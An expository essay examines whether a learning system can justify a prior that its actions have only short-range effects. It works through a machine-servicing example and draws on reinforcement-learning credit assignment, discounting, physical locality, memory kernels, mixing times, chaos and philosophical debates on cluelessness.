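# Can a learning system justify assuming that its actions have only short-range effects?

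## What the assumption says, and how it differs from caring only about the near future

A short-range prior is a starting assumption that a learning system's actions have strong effects only for a short time. The designers build it in before any data arrive, either explicitly or through their choice of training method. The assumption matters most in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Such a system has to work out which of its many past actions led to a given reward. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe this credit assignment problem as associating actions with their long-term consequences. The problem would be much easier if consequences always came quickly, because only a few recent actions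 could have caused the reward.

People disagree about whether the assumption is justified. Defenders can cite physics, past experience and the shortage of data about slow effects. Critics reply that a system trained on quick results is never exposed to the evidence that would disprove the assumption.

### A machine that may need servicing

Suppose a system looks after one machine, and each day it either services the machine, at a cost of 1, or skips the service. It might be in either of two worlds. In world S, skipping a service causes no later damage. In world L, each skip causes 300 units of damage 400 days later. The engineers who train the system count only the results from the 30 days after each action, a period called the *feedback window*.

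This case can be described in standard terms. The *history* is the learner's actions and observations so far. The *environment* is everything outside the learner that turns this history into the next observation and reward, so S and L are two candidate environments. A *policy* is the rule by which the learner chooses an action from its history. "Always skip" and "service after any day with a strange noise" are both policies. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the learner gives to the possible environments before it has seen any data. With only two candidates, the credence in world L determines the whole prior.

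Suppose the system's credence in world L is 1 in 100. Skipping a service then carries an expected later damage of 300 × 1/100 = 3, which is more than the 1 it saves, so the system should service the machine. At a credence of 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is 0.3 and the system should skip. The break-even point is 1 in 300. The machine, the prices and the system's ability to calculate are the same in both cases, so the choice depends only on the prior. In world L, a system that skips every day will have caused 120,000 units of damage by the time the first unit appears, while servicing the machine every day over that period would have cost 400.

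A learner revises its prior by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its old odds on L against S by a ratio, the probability of the new observation in world L divided by its probability in world S. If an inspector's report were four times as probable in L as in S, a credence in L of 1 in 100 (odds of 1 to 99) would rise to odds of 4 to 99, a little under 4 in 100. Everything the system sees in its 30-day window is equally probable in both worlds, so the ratio is 1 and the credence doesn't change.

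### Strong effects at long lags

To say exactly what the short-range prior claims, one needs a measure of how much an action matters some time later. The *lag*, d, is the number of time steps between an action and an effect. The usual yardstick for the size of an effect on probabilities is the total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

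The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. It is 0 when the distributions agree and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Suppose the only thing observed is whether there is a breakdown next week, and its probability is 10% after a service and 13% after a skipped one. The distance is then 0.03. Someone who sees only next week's outcome and must guess which of two equally likely actions came before it can be right with probability at most ½ + ½ TV, which is 51.5% here.

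*Dependence at lag d* is the largest change that one action can make to the probabilities of what the learner observes d steps later, with the later policy held fixed. For an environment μ and a later policy π:

D(d) = max TV( μ(xₜ₊d | h, a, π), μ(xₜ₊d | h, a′, π) )

The maximum runs over all histories h up to time t and all pairs of actions a and a′, and x includes the reward. In world S, D is 1 on the day itself, because the service costs money, and 0 at every later lag. World L has the same values except that D(400) = 1.

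The values just given for S and L assume that the later policy is a timetable settled in advance. If the later policy were instead "do tomorrow what you did today", a single skip would lead to skips forever, and dependence would be 1 at every lag even in world S, although the machine would not be the cause.

Total variation also does not measure stakes. An action that shifts the probability of an event by 0.01 has weak dependence by this measure, whether the event reduces the reward by 3 units or 3 million. If the reward on any one day lies within a range of width R, an action can change the expected reward at lag d by at most R × D(d). Someone who believes dependence is weak can therefore conclude that the consequences are small only if they can also put a bound on how bad one day can be.

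A *short-range prior* gives a small probability, at long lags d, to environments where the effect is strong, say D(d) ≥ 0.1. This probability need not be zero, but the best action can depend on how fast it falls. The following examples assume that world L accounts for all of it at lag 400. If the probability starts at 1 and halves every 30 days, it is about 1 in 10,000 by day 400, so the expected damage from a skip is 0.03 and skipping is clearly better. If it falls as 1/d, it is 1 in 400, the expected damage is 0.75, and skipping is still better. If it falls as 1/√d, it is 1 in 20, the expected damage is 15, and the system should service the machine every day. All three priors make late effects less likely than early ones, but the best action is not the same under all three, so "effects usually come soon" is too vague to act on. An argument for the short-range prior has to show how fast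 the probability falls, not only that it falls.

### Three ways to ignore day 400

A system that skips every service may do so because it assigns a low probability to damage on day 400, because it gives little weight to anything that happens on day 400, or because day 400 never counted in its training. People often confuse these conditions because the behaviour is the same.

The first is a belief, and the short-range prior is an example. The second is a preference. Designers usually express it as a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for every day of delay. A system that is certain it lives in world L, with a discount factor of 0.98 a day, values 300 units of damage 400 days off at about 0.09, and skips. At 0.99, it values the same damage at about 5.4 and services the machine. In both cases, its beliefs about the machine are correct. The third is a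 property of the training procedure. With a 30-day window, a skip always scores 1 better than a service in both world S and world L, so training pushes the policy towards skipping even if the system could predict the damage.

They differ in what would correct them. Good evidence for world L would correct the believer but not the discounter, who already knew. The system trained on a window will keep learning to skip until somebody lengthens the window past 400 days or scores its actions in some other way.

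In *IID vs Myopia*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski gives a notation for the second and third conditions that specifies, for each decision n and each reward i, how much decision n is supposed to value reward i. Under exponential discounting, the weight shrinks by a constant factor with each step of delay. Under what Demski calls absolute myopia, the extreme case, each decision counts only its own immediate reward. A 30-day window gives full weight for 30 days and none after that. Unlike exponential discounting, the window makes the system's earlier and later decisions inconsistent, because the reward of day 40 counts for nothing on day 1 but in full on day 15. All of these weights describe what a decision is for and contain no probabilities, so one could combine any of these schemes with any prior.

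A *myopic objective* counts only near-term reward, whatever the learner believes about later effects. Designers sometimes want such objectives as a safety measure, as Shah and co-authors (2025) do in a training method that combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval.

The differences stop mattering when experience really does come in separate episodes, like games of chess, and nothing done in one game affects the next. As Demski notes, it then makes sense to be myopic about everything beyond the current episode, because strategies that reach across episodes have nothing to gain. A true belief, a limited goal and a limited window all lead to the same play. In world L, however, the engineers cut the machine's experience into 30-day pieces, even though what it does in one piece can affect later ones.

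### Is credit that fades with time a belief or a preference?

The distinction is hard to draw in practice, as a discussion under another of Demski's posts, *The Credit Assignment Problem*, illustrates. The post asks whether a system can learn to act without first having some model of which actions lead to which rewards. A commenter, whom Demski calls Rohin elsewhere in the thread, offered REINFORCE as a counterexample.

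REINFORCE is an old, simple learning method. The system plays through a whole run and adds up the reward, then makes every action in the run more probable if the total is large and less probable if it is small. Grosse and Ba note in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20* that the method does no credit assignment, since it adjusts good and bad moves in a run the same way. It works over many runs because good moves appear more often in good runs. Demski objected that this depends on episodes. Whoever decides where a run ends assumes that actions outside the run don't affect the rewards inside it. If the run never ends, the system never gets a total and so never learns.

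Rohin then proposed a version without episodes, in which each reward triggers an adjustment to all the actions taken so far, with less weight on older actions. He expected it to work somewhat, but said his confidence was very weak and thought nobody could prove anything interesting about it. Demski first read the decaying weight as a fixed model of consequences. On that reading, the weight is effectively a short-range prior, because actions matter more to rewards that are close in time and nothing else is relevant.

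A few comments later he changed his mind. He wrote that the method will certainly penalize or reward the wrong actions, but that the errors should average out because actions wrongly punished on one occasion will be wrongly rewarded on another. The weight is then better understood as a "true discounting function", which describes how much the system cares about distant rewards.

The machine example supports his claim up to a point. Suppose that in world L the weight falls by 3% a day and the system chooses at random between skipping and servicing. When 300 units of damage arrive, nearly all the blame goes to choices from the last few weeks, which didn't cause it. Those weeks contain skips and services in their usual proportions, so the misplaced blame cancels out in the long run. The skip that caused the damage happened 400 days earlier and has a weight of about 5 in a million, so it is blamed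 for only 0.0015 units, less than the 1 unit it saved. The system therefore learns to skip, as it would if it had a complete model of world L and discounted at 3% a day.

The second reading also has a problem. Practical reinforcement learning often uses fading credit of this kind, and *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota, 2019) proved that the usual form of it need not follow the gradient of any function, including the discounted total. In a constructed example, the exact average update drives the policy towards the worst possible result by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure. The proof concerns learning in episodes, so it does not transfer directly to Rohin's endless run, but it does show that we cannot infer a preference from a decaying weight alone.

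People who use such weights generally don't intend them to express a preference for the near future. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the fading update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted goal, because discounted totals rarely reflect what practitioners want. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2025), a reposting of work from the early 2000s, states more explicitly that the discount factor reflects an assumption that recent actions are more likely to have caused a reward, which is almost word for word Demski's first reading.

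There are also theorems, contrary to what Rohin supposed. In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011, first published in 2001), Baxter and Bartlett analysed a method that aims to maximise undiscounted long-run average reward. It learns from one unbroken run and lets credit fade by a factor β at each step. They showed that the method's direction of improvement is close to the correct one if 1/(1 − β) exceeds the environment's *mixing time*, which is how long a process takes to become nearly independent of where it started. According to the companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), the bias is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by (1 − β). Moving β towards 1 extends credit further back and reduces the bias, but it makes the estimates noisier.

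For the machine, a β of 0.97 corresponds to a reach of about 33 days, which is ample in world S. In world L the traces of a skip last 400 days, so β would have to be about 0.9975 or higher. For anyone who wants good average performance, 0.97 is therefore safe only if the environment is like S, and choosing it means assuming that effects are short-range. Demski allows in the post that real life may well return to the same situations eventually, but he puts the mixing time on the scale of the heat death of the universe. A guarantee that depends on mixing is therefore more useful for a well-bounded task than for an agent acting in the world at large.

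Which of Demski's two readings applies depends on the designer. The same line of code represents a preference if its designer cares less about later reward, and an assumption about the environment if the designer cares about day 400 as much as day 1. The system's behaviour won't show which it represents. Another commenter suggested that people solve the problem by discounting. Demski answered that discount curves may describe human choices in some circumstances without being how people learn.

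The difference matters for justification because a preference for early reward cannot be false and needs no evidence. But an engineer who cares about the 300 units cannot defend the system's decision to skip by calling its belief a preference.

### What "justified" could mean

The plainest sense is that the prior is true. Since a prior is a set of probabilities, this could mean that strong dependence at long lags is as rare as the prior implies among the environments in which such systems actually work. If 1 machine in 1,000 is of type L, a credence of 1 in 1,000 is correct in this sense, whether or not anyone has grounds for it.

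A prior can also be rational on the evidence. Engineers who know how bearings wear and have read the manufacturer's records may have good reason to give world L a probability of 1 in 1,000, and their reason is no worse if this machine turns out to be an exception. The evidence is the designers', since the learner has none when it starts. A prior is *miscalibrated* if its probabilities differ from those the designers' evidence supports. For example, if the evidence supports 1 in 100 and an engineer who believes that figure installs 1 in 1,000, the system will skip service when it should service the machine.

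The engineer might still be justified in the remaining sense, because a prior can be useful even when it is false. One possible reason is statistical. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced a widely used way of scoring actions, has two settings that make distant rewards count for less, and presents both as part of a trade between bias and variance. A user of the method accepts a somewhat wrong estimate in return for a steadier one, and need not believe that distant effects are absent. Another possible reason is safety, if a system that predicts no distant effects has less reason to plan for them. Either defence has to weigh the benefit against the harm the error does. In world L the error loses 299 units for every skip, and a prior that steadies learning in the first month may be ruinous by the second year.

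## The argument from physical locality

The most general reason to think the short-range prior is true comes from physics. As far as anyone knows, nothing acts across a gap in time. A skipped service can damage a machine 400 days later only by changing something today, which changes something tomorrow, and so on. If the laws of nature connect each moment only to the next, it seems natural for a learner to expect its actions to mainly affect what comes next.

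### From Hume to neural networks

The idea is older than modern physics. David Hume, in *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), held that nothing can operate at a time or place even slightly removed from its own. He wrote that where distant things seem to produce one another, people commonly find a chain of causes between them, and presume one where they cannot find it. He also cited a maxim that an object which exists for a while without producing its effect is not the sole cause of that effect, because something else must have set it off. In *New Slant on the EPR-Bell Experiment*, Evans, Price and Wharton (2010) call the same intuition locality and describe it in modern terms, saying that an indirect effect travels through a series of events, each directly causing the next.

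*How do Laws Produce the Future?* (2024) makes the temporal half of this more exact. It calls a law of motion temporally local if the law determines what happens next using only the properties that things have at a given moment, or in an arbitrarily short stretch just before it. The short stretch is included because positions at a single instant do not fix velocity. Newton's second law is local in this sense. One exception is a version of electromagnetism without fields, in which a charge responds directly to where other charges were earlier. Adding the field makes the law local again.

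Write s for the *state*, the complete physical condition of the environment, and a for the learner's action. Locality in time then amounts to

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, everything earlier) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The full present state *screens off* the past, which means that once the present state is known, knowing the past doesn't help predict the future. For example, someone who knew a machine's exact condition this morning could not forecast its behavior any better by reading its service record.

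Quantum mechanics complicates this argument. *On the Role of Locality in the Bose-Marletto-Vedral Effect* (2024) notes that physicists have no agreed definition of locality in time. They also still dispute whether quantum mechanics obeys it. In *Locality, Probability and the Relevance of History*, Horvat (2026) accepts that influences come only from the immediate past but doubts that knowing the immediate past makes earlier events irrelevant to predicting the present. He proposes a weaker condition, that the probabilities of the events just before now fix the probability of an event now. He takes certain correlations between distant particles as evidence that history is, in a sense, relevant. The dispute is about delicate laboratory effects, so a defender of the short-range prior can reasonably set it aside when considering machines and warehouses.

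*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) uses locality to help explain how a neural network with a few million adjustable numbers can succeed when the possible functions vastly outnumber the possible networks. A typical yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to write down, which exceeds the number of atoms in the universe once n passes 260. The paper argues that physics generates only a tiny, unusually simple subset of these functions, partly because of locality.

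Their example for time is a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. If a formula for the probability of a recording may include a term for every pair of readings, it needs (n+1)(n+2)/2 numbers, or 501,501 for a thousand readings. If only neighbouring readings interact directly, the formula needs 2n numbers by their count, or 2,000. If the same rule also holds at every moment, 3 are enough. They add that a prior spread evenly over all formulas up to some high degree might be bad for real applications, since nearly all of it would fall on the most complicated formulas.

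This is probably the defender's best argument from physics. Learners do well in the actual world because they assume something like locality, so it would be perverse to build one without that assumption. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that counting parameters does not explain how networks find the functions that recognise a dog from pixels, which is the interesting question. The short-range prior also faces a more direct difficulty. The three numbers describe how neighbouring readings are linked, and depending on their values, the correlation between readings d steps apart can be 0.9ᵈ, which is soon negligible, or 0.999ᵈ, which lasts for thousands of steps. The rule is equally local and equally easy to learn in both cases.

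### Local laws with lasting effects

Screening off concerns what the past adds to a prediction once the present is known, whereas dependence at lag d is the total effect of an action by any route. Suppose the system skipped a service on day 0. Someone who knows the full state on day 399 learns nothing more about day 400 from hearing about the skip, but the skip may have caused that state.

World L can run on a local law. The machine could contain a tray with 400 slots. Each skip drops a pebble into slot 1, every pebble moves along one slot each night, and a pebble that falls out of slot 400 does 300 units of damage. What happens each night depends only on where the pebbles were that evening. Lin and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that if the next step of a process needs information about the past, one can redefine the present state to include that information.

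The tray is contrived, but a latch, which is much simpler, also produces long delays. The latch is a single hidden bit. An action on day 0 either sets it to 1 or leaves it at 0, and no later action affects it. If the bit is 1, it resets permanently to 0 each night with probability p. The learner sees only whether a fault occurs each day, which has a probability of 60% when the bit is 1 and 10% when it is 0.

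After d nights, a bit that started at 1 is still 1 with probability (1 − p)ᵈ. The probability of a fault is therefore 0.1 + 0.5(1 − p)ᵈ after one action and 0.1 after the other, so

D(d) = 0.5 (1 − p)ᵈ

| | Bit still set at lag 30 | D(30) | Bit still set at lag 400 | D(400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 4.2% | 0.021 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ % | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| p = 0.001 | 97.0% | 0.485 | 67.0% | 0.335 |

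With p = 0.1, the effect takes 16 days to fall below 0.1, the threshold used earlier for a strong effect. With p = 0.001, it takes 1,609 days, more than four years. The two latches differ only in p. Locality puts no limit on p, and at p = 0 the effect never fades.

Better sensors would not shorten the effect either. If the learner could read the bit directly, D(400) for the slow latch would rise from 0.335 to 0.67. The learner would have better evidence, though, because it could see on the first day what it had done.

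### What happens when variables drop out

Physicists face a similar problem whenever they follow a few quantities in a system that has too many to track. Chorin and Stinis, in *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, illustrate it with billiards. Suppose someone tracks only the first three balls on a table. The second ball strikes the seventh, which is untracked, and the seventh later strikes the third. The motion of the third ball now depends on where the second was some time ago, although every collision was local.

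The *Mori–Zwanzig formalism*, which physicists developed around the 1960s, turns this observation into an equation. Two quantities are enough to show how it works. Let x be a machine's vibration, which the learner measures, and y the roughness of a bearing, which it does not. Suppose they change according to

dx/dt = −a x + b y

dy/dt = k x − c y

A bearing's vibration dies down at rate a, and the bearing's roughness adds to the vibration. Vibration also roughens the bearing, which wears smooth again at rate c. This law is local because each rate of change depends only on present values.

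To get rid of y, solve its equation. Today's roughness is whatever remains of the original roughness, plus whatever remains of the roughness that vibration has added since:

y(t) = y(0) e^(−ct) + k ∫₀ᵗ e^(−cs) x(t−s) ds

Substituting this into the equation for x gives

dx/dt = −a x(t) + bk ∫₀ᵗ e^(−cs) x(t−s) ds + b y(0) e^(−ct)

This equation is exact, and y appears in it only through its starting value. Eliminating y, however, makes the present change in vibration depend on all past vibration.

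The general result has the same form. te Vrugt and Wittkowski (2020), in *Projection operators in statistical mechanics*, write it, for a set A of variables that one decides to keep, as

dA/dt = Ω A(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) A(t−s) ds + F(t)

The derivation splits the rate of change of A into Ω A(t), which the present values of A account for, and a remainder. It then follows the remainder as it evolves among the removed variables. Past values of A account for part of the result, and the memory kernel K gives the strength of their effect after each delay s. The rest is F, which physicists call the random force. It reflects the removed variables' unknown starting values.

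In the bearing example the kernel is bk e^(−cs), so the memory lasts roughly 1/c. If c is 0.1 a day, about 5% of the kernel's initial strength is left after 30 days. If c is 0.001, 67% is left after 400 days. Removed variables that change slowly produce long memories, provided influence passes from the kept variables to the removed ones and back again, as *Optimal Prediction for Hamiltonian partial differential equations* points out. If b or k is zero, there is no memory term.

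An action that changes the roughness directly, such as leaving out the oil, changes y(0), so its effect appears in the random force F and not through the kernel. A learner that treated F as noise would therefore treat the result of its own action as noise.

Physicists often drop the memory term. According to te Vrugt and Wittkowski, this requires the kept variables to change slowly and the kernel to vanish quickly by comparison. The kept set must therefore contain every slow variable, but the formalism cannot identify which variables those are. Dropping the term works for ordinary fluids, where densities of mass, momentum and energy are enough. But in the example in *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction*, the removed variables have exactly the same time scale as the kept ones. Chorin and Stinis report that the range of the memory in the much-studied Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation varies dramatically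 with whether the kept set includes all the unstable components. They also find it astonishing that so much work relies on an unstated assumption of instant forgetting. A designer who picks a short-range prior because the physics is local makes the same assumption, and usually knows less about the missing variables than a physicist does.

The formalism also has limits as evidence. Widder and Schilling (2026), in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics*, show that the derivation is rigorous for some simple ways of choosing which variables to keep but remains heuristic in general. They also argue that the "memory" term measures coupling between kept and removed variables, which may have nothing to do with memory. In one construction, they keep the slow part of a system and remove the fast part, and the memory term vanishes because the two do not interact. Similarly, the latch needs no memory term if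 the learner can see the bit, yet the bit may still be set 400 days later. A short memory kernel therefore does not prove that the effects of actions are short-lived.

### How quickly differences fade

What the short-range prior needs is a fact about rates. The usual one is the mixing time. With the later policy fixed, a common way to make it exact is

t_mix(ε) = the smallest t for which TV(state t steps after s, state t steps after s′) ≤ ε for all starting states s and s′

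The tolerance ε is often 1/4. Once the mixing time has passed, even an observer who sees everything can barely tell which of two actions the learner took, so D(d) is at most ε at every longer lag. For the latches, the mixing time at that tolerance is 14 days when p = 0.1 and 1,386 days when p = 0.001. Researchers can measure mixing times in particular environments, but they cannot deduce them from locality.

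The shape of the decay matters as well as its speed. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) studied processes with finitely many states where each step depends only on the present state. If such a process can reach every state from every other and does not run in a fixed cycle, the information that one moment carries about another falls exponentially with the time between them. The rate depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which is 1 − p for the latch. The decay is also exponential if an observer sees only a noisy output of the process. If the process can get stuck, the information may level off above zero.

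Many real sequences show a slower decline. Lin and Tegmark found that the information fell roughly as a power of the distance in English and French text, the notes of a Bach partita and about 178 million bases of a human chromosome. None of these sequences records what follows from an agent's actions, distance along a chromosome is not time, and much of the long-range information in the Wikipedia sample seems to come from page markup. Still, the measurements count against the idea that exponential fading is the normal case in a world with local laws.

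Suppose two effects have shrunk to a tenth of their original size by day 30, one exponentially and the other following the power law d^(−0.68), where d is the day. By day 400, about 5 parts in 100 trillion of the first effect remain, compared with 1.7% of the second. If the second effect would cost 300 units at full size, the remaining 1.7% costs about 5 units, which is still more than the price of a service.

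A machine with a large number of latches can produce a power law. If their values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)ᵈ is 1/(d + 1). Each latch fades exponentially, but the slow ones make up a growing share of what is left. With any finite number of latches, the decline eventually becomes exponential, as Lin and Tegmark's theorem requires, at the slowest latch's rate.

Slow variables are common in ordinary physics. Metal worn off a bearing does not grow back. A stock, such as the water in a tank or the money in an account, changes only through what flows in and out, so a single addition lasts until the outflow removes it. Energy and momentum in an isolated system can spread out but cannot disappear. Te Vrugt and Wittkowski cite conservation to explain why a fluid's flow varies much more slowly than its molecules do. People also build things to hold their state,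 such as locks and computer memory. Locality also does not guarantee that effects shrink, since small effects grow in chaotic systems.

### The trace in between

Locality does establish something useful about delayed effects. If an action changes the probabilities of what happens on day 400, it must also have changed the physical state on every day before that. For any intermediate time k, with the later actions settled in advance,

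D(d) ≤ TV( sₜ₊ₖ after a, sₜ₊ₖ after a′ ), for every k from 1 to d

The reason is that the state at lag k screens off the action from whatever the learner observes at lag d. The same process produces the observation from that state whichever action was taken, and running two distributions through the same process cannot move them further apart. Lin and Tegmark use the corresponding rule for information, the data-processing inequality. In world L the distance is 1 throughout, so an inspector who could see everything would know for certain, on any of the 400 days, whether the system had skipped the service. This is a checkable version of Hume's chain of causes.

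However, the inspector has to look in the right place. Suppose a ground station signals a spacecraft ten light-hours away and gets its reply after twenty hours. For most of that time, the only trace outside the station's own records is far off in space. A trace can also be undetectable by any single sensor. Suppose a machine uses two switches to record whether a service was skipped. The switches match after a service and differ after a skip, but each is up or down at random. A sensor on only one switch would not reveal whether the service was skipped.

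A learner that did see the whole state could get around its short feedback window by watching machines at every stage of wear, learning how wear grows from one day to the next, and chaining 400 one-day predictions together. But the errors can add up. If each one-day prediction is off by a total variation distance of 0.001, the prediction for day 400 may be off by as much as 0.4. The training would still have to score a skip by the predicted damage, not only by the 30 days of results.

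An inspection that sometimes misses the trace can still change what the system should do. Suppose the engineers give world L a credence of 1 in 100. This is above the break-even point of 1 in 300, so the system should service the machine. The engineers inspect it the day after a skip, using a method that would find the trace 90% of the time in world L and never raises a false alarm in world S. If they find nothing, the odds on L fall from 1:99 to 1:990, or a credence of about 1 in 1,000. This is below the break-even point, so the system may now skip. Any method with a better than 67% chance of finding the trace in world L would have been enough. But to know that chance, the engineers must already know which parts of the machine could hold a trace.

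## The argument that distant effects average out

A defender of the short-range prior can concede that actions have effects at every lag but argue that a learner may ignore the late ones. Nobody can tell in advance whether a late effect will be good or bad, the argument goes, so the good and bad possibilities cancel in expectation. Philosophers developed most of this argument, and most of the replies to it, while discussing ethics. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences has the same problem as the learner, because the consequences continue indefinitely and people can see only the first few.

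### Moore, Smart and the ripples on a pond

G. E. Moore stated the problem in "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He wrote that nobody calculates effects more than a few centuries ahead, and that people usually think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good over a few years, months or even days. That is reasonable only if later consequences will not generally reverse the balance. Moore called this a "large postulate" and suggested a possible defence. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever action one took. An action makes a prominent difference in one place at first, but later leaves only "trifling modifications" spread over a wide area, and most things of great importance are prominent. He did not claim to have proved this, and he thought that without a proof nobody could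 call one action even probably better than another.

J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), suggested that remote consequences fade like the furthest ripples on a pond after a stone drops in. He gave Adam and Eve's decision whether to have a child as an exception, because they choose between the end of the human race and an endless line of descendants, and that difference does not shrink over time. He argued that ordinary parents can ignore the distant future if ecological forces will determine the later population whatever they do. Smart found it plausible that remote consequences fade, but did not know how to prove it.

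His example of ordinary parents depends on a mechanism that restores the population. Similarly, an overhaul that returns a machine to the same condition whatever its service history would erase the effects of skipped services. Where no such mechanism exists, effects need not die away. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across a road. The help delays both of them by a few seconds, which delays people they meet. A few seconds can determine which sperm fertilises an egg, so the delay may well change which child somebody conceives that day. Everything that child does is partly a result of the help, and the number of people whose existence depends on it grows with each generation.

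### A small push in a chaotic system

A simple formula shows how an action can change everything later without changing anybody's forecast. Let a number x between 0 and 1 describe the environment. Each day, double x and drop the whole-number part:

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ mod 1

Starting from 0.3, the values run 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Suppose the learner can either leave x alone or add one billionth to it. The gap between the two possible histories doubles every day, reaching about a millionth on day 10 and more than half the range on day 29. After that it keeps changing but never disappears.

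Now suppose the learner read x once, just before acting, and knows it only to within an interval of width 1/1,024, with every value in the interval equally likely. The interval also doubles in width every day. By day 10 it covers the whole range evenly, whichever action the learner took, so the two forecasts are identical from then on. Before day 10, the total variation distance between them is about a millionth.

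*Influence* is the difference an action makes to what actually happens. *Predictable influence* is the difference it makes to the probabilities someone can assign from the available evidence. Here influence grows to the size of the whole range while predictable influence falls to zero. Dependence at lag d measures predictable influence, because it compares probabilities given the learner's history. A chaotic environment can therefore fit the short-range prior even if every action changes the entire future.

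Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, similarly distinguishes two doubts about improving the far future. The first is that no one could make a large and lasting difference, even if they knew all the objective chances. The second is that some actions would make such a difference, but no one can identify them. He finds the second much more plausible, because someone who knew all the chances could write a book of instructions for the right people and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it.

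Some actions still have predictable long-term effects in a chaotic system, however. Suppose the machine breaks down on any day when x is above 0.95, which happens on 5% of days. If skipping a service permanently lowers that threshold to 0.90, the forecast chance of a breakdown rises to 10% for every later day, because the daily doubling scrambles x but does not change the threshold.

### What survives a long chain of steps

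The alignment researcher John Wentworth turned this observation into a general result in *The Telephone Theorem*. He named it after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words usually get garbled, but if each player passes on a message as long as the one they heard, the last player receives a message of the original length.

Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on be the complete states of the environment at later moments, where each state depends on the past only through the state just before it. The *mutual information* I(M₀; Mₙ) is the amount by which knowing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀. By the data-processing inequality, which also underlies the locality argument, this amount cannot rise from one step to the next. Since it also cannot fall below zero, it must approach a limit. Close to that limit, each further step loses almost nothing, so any remaining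 information is passed on almost perfectly.

Wentworth then shows what perfect transmission requires. A step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses nothing about M₀ only if there are functions f and g such that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | f(Mₙ))

Some feature of the state must carry over exactly, and it must contain all the information the state holds about the original message. In a closed box of gas, chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty about each molecule until the details are useless for prediction. Energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same, so they still help to predict the gas much later. The example depends on randomness, because if the molecules followed exact, reversible laws, the complete state would lose no information at any step, and the theorem would not single out any feature.

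The match has to become exact only in the limit, which leaves room for redundant copies. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to the length of an original, with a random error of standard deviation σ in each, then cutting two from each of those, and so on. No single string preserves the length. But the errors partly cancel in the average of each generation, and the variance of that average around the original length is

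σ²/2 + σ²/4 + σ²/8 + … = σ²

After any number of generations, the strings together still give as much information about the original as one noisy measurement of it. Averaging preserves an effect here, though in this debate it is usually given as a reason that effects disappear.

The theorem suggests a shape for a reasonable prior. Most of what an action changes will leave no usable trace at long lags, while the few changes that reach a conserved quantity may last indefinitely. Let q be the probability that an action makes a strong change of the lasting kind, and suppose the probability of any other strong effect halves every 30 days. Then

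P(strong dependence at lag d) = q + (1 − q) × 2^(−d/30)

By day 400 the second part is negligible, but q does not shrink, and the theorem does not give its value. If world L again accounts for all the strong dependence at that lag, the system should service the machine whenever q is above the break-even point of about 1 in 300.

The theorem also supports "few but strong" less than it may appear to. It does not limit the number of conserved quantities. Wentworth wrote in a comment under the post that he hopes to find simple conditions that would keep long-range correlations low-dimensional, so that a few numbers could summarise them. The surviving information could also be slight, as long as it stops shrinking. Finally, the result concerns the limit of a very long chain. A reader's review below the theorem notes that the proof assumes the information stabilises exactly, when in reality it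 may converge slowly. This matters for the machine because the lag is finite. The slow latch conserves nothing exactly, but its effect is still strong after 400 days.

### Symmetric and structured ignorance

If some late effects do survive, the averaging argument needs each to be as likely to be good as bad. Even then, Greaves distinguishes effects that cancel in fact from effects that cancel in expectation. Suppose an action has n independent late effects, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average size of their total grows as the square root of n and is about 80 for 10,000 effects, far larger than a foreseeable benefit of 1. Greaves concludes that the action with the better foreseeable effects turns out better overall in only about half of cases. The *expected* total, though, is exactly zero. Helping an old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but failing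 to help her could just as plausibly do so, and someone choosing by expected value can leave both possibilities out.

The philosopher James Lenman rejects this argument. His *cluelessness* objection is that nobody has any idea of the long-term results of an action, so a theory that judges actions by their results cannot guide anyone. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a textbook account, gives the example of a doctor who, centuries ago, saved a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that such unforeseeable effects do not change ordinary judgments of expected value.

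According to Greaves, Lenman objects to the step from "no reason to favour either story" to "equal probability". That step uses the *principle of indifference*, which leads to contradictions when unrestricted. If all you know is that someone will take a book of a single colour from a shelf, you could give red a probability of ½ by splitting the possibilities into red and not red, or 1/n by listing n colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails but thinks some restricted version must be right. Without one, she argues, nobody could give heads a probability of ½ for an unfamiliar coin, or draw conclusions from medical trials in the standard way, which starts from a flat prior. She admits that nobody yet knows how to formulate the restriction in most cases of interest.

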